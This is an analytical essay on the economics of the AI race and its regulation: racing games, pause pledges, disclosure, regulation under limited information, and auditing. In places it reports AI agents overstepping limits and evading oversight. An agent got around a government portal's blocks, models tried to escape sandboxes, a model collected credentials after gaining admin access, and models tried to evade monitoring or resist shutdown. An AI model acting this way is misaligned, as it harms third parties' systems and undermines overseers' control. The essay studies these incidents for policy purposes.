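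The race for the atomic bomb shows that ignorance can also be dangerous. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The scientists found ignition very unlikely, but some remained worried until after the first test. Emery and his co-authors attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But better information might not have been enough. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose.

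A disclosure law could therefore have unintended effects on the race. If developers had to reveal how capable their unreleased models were, each would learn how close its rivals were, and two that were nearly level might speed up. Publishing how they test those models would reveal less about who was ahead.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The simple race between two developers can take this form. Suppose each developer must either be cautious and spend 10% of its budget on speed, or be fast and spend 33%. The table shows each developer's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, when the prize is worth $500 billion.

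| | Both cautious | Both fast | One fast, one cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed winner loses only the prize | 225 each | 167 each | fast 256, cautious 104 |
| A disaster also costs each developer $500bn | 175 each | 0 each | fast 117, cautious −36 |

If only the prize is at risk, a developer does better by being fast, whether its rival is cautious (256 against 225) or fast (167 against 104). This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster would also cost each developer $500 billion, a developer would still do better by being fast against a fast rival, but would now do better by being cautious against a cautious one (175 against 117). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate but may each be tempted to chase a hare. If a disaster cost each developer more than about 2.3 times the prize, caution would be best whatever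 the rival did.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay with a game of its own, argues that the real race is a stag hunt if the risk is high enough. In that game, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, and nothing happens if neither does. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from losing control of the AI, and p the chance of losing control. A side whose rival has stopped gains by building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD. The race therefore becomes a stag hunt when

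p > W / (W + D)

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a side that believes its rival has stopped isn't worried about losing.

One commenter on the essay objects that W may be larger than it seems, since a leader who gets superintelligence soon might escape ageing and death. If winning is as good as losing control is bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The two sides may also disagree about p. A developer that thinks it is unusually careful might put its own risk at 5% and everyone else's at 20%. With a threshold of 10%, it will want to build even if its rivals stop. If every developer thinks this way, they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

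In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study a race between two countries. They assume that one of the countries will certainly develop AGI, so the only choice is whether to accelerate. The essay instead allows both sides to stop, which explains much of the disagreement. The two accounts still partly agree, because Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

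What a government would have to do depends on which game developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers that agree to slow down will want to break the agreement, so somebody has to punish those that do. In a stag hunt, each will keep the agreement if it is confident that the others will, so it may be enough for somebody to check that they do. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race while firms are developing AGI but makes the race unstable near the end, when one firm could break away and finish.

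### Pausing and pacing

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The race models predict this kind of change, because a developer can pause and still win only if it has a long lead. But developers are also most likely to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy lets Anthropic continue development when a pause might matter most.

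Anthropic's condition for pausing also gives its rivals little reason to slow down. If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever they did, they could have gotten it to pause by pausing themselves. Under the new policy, Anthropic might not pause however careful its rivals are, because the decision depends on how far ahead Anthropic is.

Amodei proposed a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. In 2023, he had thought that slowing down made little sense because models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. His three-step plan called for independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between developers,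 and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators but put off the other two steps until others would join, as would be expected of a company facing competition.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he had a business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him. Musk had suggested in July that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for a standards body.

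This looks like a stag hunt in which everyone has just agreed to hunt the stag, but words alone are weak evidence of what the players will do. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in such a game may want the others to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. In the example where a disaster costs each developer $500 billion, a developer that secretly plans to be fast expects $117 billion if its rival is cautious and nothing if its rival is also fast. It would therefore praise caution as warmly as a developer that meant it. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry, like David Sacks, suspected that the proposals were self-serving.

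Altman's promise would also be hard to check. He wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and that AI would still progress rapidly, only more slowly than it could have, because safeguards are expensive. An outsider can't observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without them. A promise to let in evaluators is more useful, since evaluators inside the company can see whether it runs the tests it has announced. It could also be the kind of believable commitment that leads rivals to slow down in the Chicago model, if the evaluators are free to report what they find.

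Altman seems less worried than Amodei about antitrust law. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust waiver or a new law. The simple race supports Altman on small slowdowns, since a developer could gain by slowing from 33% to 28% alone. It supports Amodei on much larger ones, because a developer that slowed to 10% alone would lose, while two that did so together would both gain.

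President Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he thought America might lose its lead to China. An agreement that leaves somebody out does involve such a trade-off. Suppose three developers are racing and risk only the prize, so each puts 40% into speed. If two of them agree to put in only 20%, the third does best by slowing down a little, to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 40% to 27%, but the outsider's chance of winning rises from 33% to 47%. Whether the agreement is worthwhile depends on how much worse it would be for the outsider to win, but in the game every loss to a rival is equally bad.

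## What developers know that customers and regulators do not

Agreements between developers to slow down, and safety rules set for them, work only if the other developers or the regulator can check compliance. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model once it is on sale, because anyone with an account can test it, but they learn much less about what happens before then.

### What only the developer sees

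Customers and regulators know least about unreleased models. A developer's staff may use a new model for months before the public hears of it, sometimes without the safeguards that public models have. Outsiders rarely learn about accidents that happen during this period unless the company reports them or a victim notices.

Developers also keep most of their training methods private, which can reveal dangers that test results don't. Suppose a developer finds that its model lies in 5% of tests, retrains it on similar tests, and then finds no lies. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognize the tests. A customer who sees only the final result won't know there was ever a problem, or which tests the developer never ran.

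Some of this appears in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their test results. Developers can be frank in them. Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model had tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Anthropic stressed that these tests gave the model no other way to complete its task. But the developer decides what goes into a system card, and the public doesn't see it until the model comes out.

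Government institutes can check some of developers' safety claims. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that safeguards were improving. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. An ordinary customer couldn't have discovered this, and even the institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

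Independent evaluators have the same difficulty. METR noted in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. An evaluator that accepts such conditions may learn more, but its readers can't be sure what it left out.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, roughly measures how much developers publish. It scores companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, tests and users. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. The average across all 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had changed many of the questions.

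IBM scored 95, so a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier, where rivals would learn more from the answers. The index also measures openness rather than safety, and some of its questions have little to do with accidents, so OpenAI's score of 35 can't be read as the share of necessary information about its risks that outsiders have.

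### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

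Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the portal holds combined figures on health care and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But the agent read parts of the server's internal program files and created a small test file there. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had blocked the agent, but the agent had found a way around the blocks.

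| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in America) | The agent breaks into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, finds the email | OpenAI and the agency |
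| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security hole | OpenAI and the agency |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | OpenAI and the government |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the break-in | Everyone |

For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew what OpenAI's agent had done. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but the government didn't. If a law had required OpenAI to report the break-in within three days of discovering it, the email would have arrived about 26 days earlier. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by Services Australia, could have shortened the initial 54-day delay.

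OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but the portal still had the security hole, and a criminal could have found it during the four weeks OpenAI was investigating.

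The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese said the official investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the break-in.

Long delays in disclosing harmful incidents are common. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which AI agents did harmful things that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully explained the cause in 24% of cases and named the exact model and version in only 12%. The true median may be longer, because Manifold could count only incidents that had become public.

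### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had behaved in ways independent evaluators would consider problematic. The behavior included escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring. Many of the incidents had not been made public.

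That figure comes from unnamed sources and covers very different kinds of event. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* points out that some were ordinary internal tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. According to The Free Press Journal, most are not known to have harmed anyone.

Readers also learn little from the number unless they know how many runs the companies examined. If models misbehaved in 1.5% of runs, as Opus 5.5 did in Anthropic's sandbox tests, two million runs would produce 30,000 incidents. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one billion runs produced 30,000 incidents, the rate would be about one in 33,000, or 500 times lower.

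So the report is plausible, but it doesn't establish that developers have lost control of their models. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many runs there were and how many incidents affected a real system outside the company. One break-in like the one in Australia is more worrying than 10,000 failed attempts to leave a sandbox in a test designed to provoke them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

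Anthropic had to reveal more about itself to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) describes the draft prospectus, in which Anthropic warned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe or even threaten humanity's survival. The company also said that its models could try to avoid being shut down, hide information or do something close to blackmail.

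Anthropic kept the warning about humanity in the version it published on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335. Anthropic also described break-ins by its models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

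The length of the list of risks isn't a good measure of the danger. Lawyers have good reason to include a risk, because leaving it out could lead to a lawsuit and including it takes only a paragraph. SpaceX, which owns xAI, described its risks in about 38 pages, but that doesn't make xAI's models safer. Investors also can't tell how likely something is from a warning that it could happen.

The figures for computing are more informative. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, citing Reuters figures, reports that the draft put Anthropic's computing spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. The company would owe about 80% of this even if it cancelled or didn't use the capacity. By November, its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute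 Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. That is about four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

One of these contracts commits Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it uses less than $110 billion worth of computing power, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

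Fixed chip contracts can make a pause in training more expensive, because the company must keep paying, whereas it could stop paying for chips rented by the week. Six weeks' share of Anthropic's payments for the year is about $8 billion. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily waste that money during a pause, because it could use the chips for safety research or to serve customers, whose demand has usually exceeded its supply. It would lose more on the contracts if an accident drove customers away, or if it had to stop selling its models as well as training them.

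An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that the financial regulator should have made Anthropic disclose whether its computing contracts would let it pause for safety reasons without a penalty. Investors would learn more from that disclosure about how Anthropic might behave in a crisis than they would from more warnings.

The final prospectus took effect on 18 November, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it priced the shares. They rose 17% on their first day of trading, which gave the company a market value of $1.3 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*, 2026). The price can reflect the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, but investors have no reason to account for the risk of extinction when they value the shares. Refusing to buy wouldn't save an investor's life, and if everyone dies, it won't matter what he owned. The high valuation therefore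 doesn't show that investors examined the risk of extinction and found it small. Common Dreams complains that a warning to shareholders gives the public no protection.

### What developers don't know either

In its prospectus, Anthropic also admits to gaps in its knowledge of its own models. According to Reuters, the company said that its models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that it might not discover them until after release, when they had already caused a serious accident. It also said that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well it had aligned them "may decline". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. If one of them were untrustworthy,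 its work could help to hide the problem.

A company has some reason to exaggerate its ignorance to investors, since admitting ignorance may protect it in court. But outside evaluators also have trouble measuring what models can do. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Test results are also harder to trust when models can recognise a test.

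Nobody can measure exactly how much of the problem comes from developers' secrecy and how much from their ignorance, but a hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that ten out of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and developers' tests find six of the ten. If developers keep the results private and release every model, a customer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous one. If a law makes developers publish the results, the customer can avoid those six. Four of the other 94 models are still dangerous, so the chance falls to 4.3%. Reducing it further requires better tests. If new tests find nine of the ten flaws and developers publish the results, the chance falls to 1.1%.

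### Bringing hidden knowledge out

Disclosure is the obvious remedy when a developer knows about a danger and customers or officials don't. Audits help when the developer might disclose misleading information. If managers also hide the problem from the auditor, neither helps much, and an employee may be the only person who can reveal it.

An employee who speaks up can lose his job, his friends and a great deal of money. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and warned them in the paperwork that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. In the earlier example of a developer that secretly skips its tests, 100 employees each had a one-in-1,000 chance of telling a journalist in any year. If legal protection raised this to one in 200, the chance of at least one of them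 talking that year would rise from 9.5% to 39%.

Anthropic's listing may help a little, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report that management has misled shareholders. But a company can endanger the public without misleading its shareholders. Some state laws, including California's SB 53, protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

When developers don't understand a risk either, the right response is instead to research better tests and take precautions that work even if the tests are wrong. If nobody knows whether an agent can escape its sandbox, for example, a developer can test it on computers with no physical connection to the internet. This takes longer and makes some tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on understanding the agent.

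A rule that makes developers publish every danger they discover also gives them a reason not to look. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 that companies may investigate their products more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it went back through old runs. If the law had punished it for what it found but not for failing to look, it might have been tempted to leave the records alone. A duty to disclose therefore works better with a duty to test and monitor.

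### Restaurant grades

Probably the best-known evidence that disclosure can make a product safer comes from restaurants in Los Angeles. Inspectors scored kitchens for hygiene, but hardly any diners saw the results until 1998, when the county introduced cards with an A, B or C for restaurants to display near the entrance. Cities within the county adopted the system at different times, and some made the cards compulsory while others left them voluntary. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences in a 2003 study to estimate the cards' effects.

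Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores rose and customers started to care about them. Restaurants with an A earned about 5.7% more than before, while those with a C earned about 1% less. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that diners weren't just moving to the ones that were already clean.

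The health result held up poorly when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in 2019. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Illness fell similarly in other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading. The higher scores may also partly reflect generous inspectors, since suspiciously many restaurants got exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. The evidence that customers responded is stronger than the evidence that fewer people got ill.

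Even if the original result were right, it would apply to only some of AI's risks. A restaurant inspector knows what a dirty kitchen looks like, whereas an AI evaluator may not know which abilities to look for. Restaurant grades are also read by the same people who might get food poisoning. A clear and accurate grade could work almost as well for a hospital choosing a medical chatbot.

Services Australia, however, never chose to let OpenAI's agent into its portal. A C grade on OpenAI's website would have helped the agency little unless someone with power over OpenAI, such as an insurer or a government, had read it and acted.

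## Whether a regulator who knows less than the developer can improve on the market

Before one of OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal, a government could have ordered the company to monitor its agents more closely. But the officials writing that rule wouldn't have known how much the extra monitoring would cost OpenAI or how often its agents misbehaved. Regulators of electricity and telephone companies have long had the same problem, and economists developed much of the theory of regulating with limited information with such companies in mind.

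### Paying for safeguards of unknown cost

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how a regulator should treat a company when only the company knows its costs. They proposed that the regulator ask the company for its costs, then set its price and subsidy by a formula that gives it no reason to lie.

Suppose a safeguard would cost one AI developer $1 billion and another $3 billion. The regulator has to pay for the work but can't tell which developer is which. To get both to install the safeguard, it must offer each $3 billion, because the first developer will claim its costs are as high as the second's. The first developer keeps the extra $2 billion. Economists call this an information rent, the gain a firm keeps because the regulator doesn't know its true costs or risks.

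The regulator can reduce the rent by offering a choice. Suppose the full safeguard at each developer is worth $5 billion to the public, and half a safeguard costs half as much but is worth $3 billion.

| What the regulator offers each developer | Benefit to the public ($bn) | Payments ($bn) | Public's net gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3bn for the full safeguard | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| $1bn for the full safeguard | 5 | 1 | 4 |
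| A choice of $2bn for the full safeguard or $1.5bn for half | 8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Its exact cost, if the regulator knew it | 10 | 4 | 6 |

When the regulator offers the choice, the second developer takes the half safeguard and just covers its costs. The first would make $1 billion from either option, so adding a dollar to the payment for the full safeguard is enough to make it choose that one. The public does better than under either simple offer, though the second developer installs less protection than it should. If the regulator paid the second developer enough to install the full safeguard, the first would ask for the same payment.

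An AI regulator would be more likely to order a safeguard than to pay for it. An order gives the developer no rent to collect, but a developer that can't cover the cost may withdraw its model. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem when the regulator can't pay the firm. It finds conditions under which a simple price cap is best, and shows that it can be right to set terms that high-cost firms can't meet. So a safety rule could be worthwhile even if it drove a developer out of the market, but every developer has a reason to claim that the rule would force it out.

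A regulator can check developers' claims about costs more easily when there are several developers. Andrei Shleifer showed in 1985 that a regulator can judge each firm's costs by those of similar firms. If one developer has installed a safeguard for $1 billion, another that says the same safeguard would cost it $3 billion will need a good explanation.

### Testing before release

Developers may also disagree with the public about how dangerous their models are. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer that is more optimistic than everyone else and finds that making it pay for the harm it causes isn't enough.

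An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new model is worth $100 billion to its users, and the developer can charge them all of it. If the model is dangerous, it will do $1,000 billion of harm. The public puts the chance that it is dangerous at 20%, while the developer puts it at 5%. A test would settle the question, but the delay would halve the model's value.

Even if the developer were liable for all the harm, it would release the model immediately, because it expects to make $50 billion that way, compared with $47.5 billion if it tests first. By the public's estimate, immediate release would lose $100 billion on average, while testing first would gain $40 billion.

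A tax on expected harm could in principle correct this, but it would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who need more discouragement. Every developer would then pretend to be worried to get a lower tax. Guerreiro and colleagues found that the regulator could avoid this problem by deciding how widely a developer may test an AI model, then approving or withdrawing it based on the results. In their economic model, this achieves the best possible outcome even if the developer couldn't pay for the harm and the regulator never learns what the developer believes.

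However, they assume that the developer and the public hold their views dogmatically, so neither learns from the other's opinion. A real developer may be optimistic because it has seen evidence that the regulator hasn't. In the example, the compulsory test costs $2.5 billion if the developer is right about the 5%, and saves $140 billion if the public is right about the 20%. Requiring the test is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a 2% chance that the public is right, so a regulator can justify it even with considerable doubt about its own judgement.

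But if the test missed more than about a fifth of dangerous AI models, a regulator that approved every model that passed would do worse than one that approved none. Testing can also cause harm. In the economic model, a small trial is nearly safe because harm grows with the number of users, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no users.

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), instead found that approval was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the ideal. In that version, everyone agrees about the risk, and the developer decides how novel its model will be. Approval stops the worst models from reaching the public. But a developer that ignores most of the harm from approved models will still build something too risky, and liability gives it a reason not to.

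The two versions of the paper address different mistakes. A developer that is liable but overconfident will release too early, and one that needs approval but isn't liable will build too recklessly. Real developers may well make both mistakes, which is a reason to combine testing, approval and liability, though neither version proves that the combination is ideal.

Asking developers what they know would be simpler for the regulator, but more competition between firms makes it harder to get reliable information from them, according to a 2024 paper by Callander and Li that Guerreiro and colleagues cite. In Shleifer's theory, rivals can reveal each other's costs, but they may be less candid about whether their technology is safe.

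### Waiting while the harm is uncertain

A regulator can also wait for evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might cause a disaster. In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology by then would be unable to give it up.

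Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. By their formula, it falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years and to 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology first in the industries where it could do the least harm, and in others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

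In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years of delay matter less in comparison.

The estimate of 40 to 60 years depends on how soon a disaster is assumed to arrive, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If a disaster would typically arrive within two years instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in about 11 to 13 years, because people would learn sooner whether to expect one. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and say there is huge uncertainty about the values they had to assume.

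Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about regulation depends less on the numbers. A single tax on AI would slow adoption in every industry, but it couldn't change which industries adopted it first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that fills its site with disinformation, so it would adopt early even though the harm to democracy was large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can do better than an unregulated market by banning AI from the most dangerous uses for a while and leaving the rest alone. The regulator needs to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, but not each company's costs.

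One argument for slower adoption assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that if people learn by using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, especially if they can later reverse course. Each argument seems right for different harms. Hospitals will discover a chatbot's faults by using it and can then switch it off, but nobody would want to learn about engineered pandemics through experience. Slower adoption also does little to prevent accidents inside a developer, which can happen before any industry has adopted the model.

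### Standards that lower safety

A regulator could set a minimum safety standard without knowing how safe products already are. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a standard can make products less safe if it is low and applies to the wrong company.

In this model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. Both companies can make the product safer, and customers pay more for a safer product. The companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue equally.

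| | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and the product must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer contributes to safety because the specialist would otherwise sell a less safe and less profitable product. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would be without the rule, and the specialist barely breaks even.

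With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies get something, some standard for the specialist alone will backfire. Such a standard backfires only if it is lower than the level of safety the companies would have reached without it.

In the last row of the table, where the regulator sets suitable standards for both companies, safety doubles and both companies earn more. They couldn't achieve this by themselves, because each would be tempted to do less than it had promised once the other had done its share. So a company that asks for regulation may simply want its business partners to keep their promises, which is a more innocent motive than regulatory capture.

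In Tsoy's model of a developer that serves several competing firms, safety standards do not backfire. A standard below the existing level of safety changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces anyone's total safety. He attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simple cost formula and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share the revenue before anyone works on safety, so the developer can do less safety work and still keep its share. In Tsoy's, the developer does its safety work before negotiating its fee, so leaving that work to its customers would give it less to charge for.

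Real contracts could follow either order, so it is hard to say how often regulation would backfire. A regulator that sets standards for AI products should still set some for the developer too, and it should check what companies already do before choosing a minimum. Both precautions are fairly easy to take. In both models, customers will pay for some safety, so neither is much help in understanding disasters that mainly hurt outsiders.

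### How much the regulator needs to know

The running example of a model that could cause a $1,000 billion disaster can show how much a regulator's ignorance reduces the benefit of regulation. When customers can't see its safety work, the developer spends $0.69 billion on safety, and spending plus expected harm comes to $10.7 billion. A rule requiring it to spend $3.0 billion lowers the total to $4.0 billion, saving $6.7 billion.

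But the regulator might be wrong about the danger. If a disaster would cost only the $100 billion that the developer already bears, the developer was spending the right amount and the rule wastes $1.4 billion. The rule is worthwhile on average if the chance of the larger harm is above about 17%, since 1.4 / (1.4 + 6.7) = 0.17.

This leaves out the costs of administration and delay. If they come to $2 billion, the chance of the larger harm has to be above 42%. If half of the required spending goes on pointless paperwork, the chance has to be above 35% even if administration and delay cost nothing.

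A regulator that is unsure can also ask for less. If p is the chance that the harm is $1,000 billion, the best amount to require, in billions of dollars, is

s = ln(2 + 18p)

| Chance that the harm is $1,000bn | Average saving from requiring $3.0bn ($bn) | Best amount to require ($bn) | Average saving from requiring it ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.0 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 17% | 0 | 1.62 | 0.6 |
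| 50% | 2.6 | 2.40 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6.7 | 3.00 | 6.7 |

As Greenwald and Stiglitz would predict, if there is any chance of the larger harm, some small intervention helps however little the regulator knows. But the gain may be too small to justify intervening. If the chance is 5%, the gain is about $80 million, less than half the annual cost of the 500-person agency in the earlier example.

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the regulator saves $2.8 billion by requiring $2.4 billion of spending. If it could find out which was true before setting the rule, it would save another $0.55 billion on average. An uninformed regulator therefore achieves about five-sixths of what a fully informed one could. That is surprisingly good, but it depends on the regulator knowing how well safety spending works, which often nobody knows.

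### Fines, auditors and who pays them

The regulator also has to enforce its rules. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could save $0.5 billion by skipping a required precaution. A fine of 3% of turnover, the most the EU's AI Act allows for this kind of offence, would be $1.5 billion. That would deter the developer only if it thought its chance of being caught and fined was more than one in three.

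Bad publicity can lower the chance of detection needed to deter a violation. If being caught would also cost the developer 1% of its $500 billion franchise, or $5 billion, a detection chance of about 8% would be enough. But investors may largely ignore an offence that mostly endangers outsiders, as they seem to do when companies break environmental laws.

The chance of detection depends on auditors, and the best evidence on how to make them honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with several hundred plants. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, but for half of the plants the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed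 fee from a central fund. Other inspectors secretly repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when 59% actually did. If AI auditors also caught only about one in eight offenders, a developer in the example above would save $0.5 billion by breaking the rule and expect to pay less than $0.2 billion for it.

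The new system made auditors far less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Duflo and colleagues also found that the plants polluted less, which matters more. The drop was modest and came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

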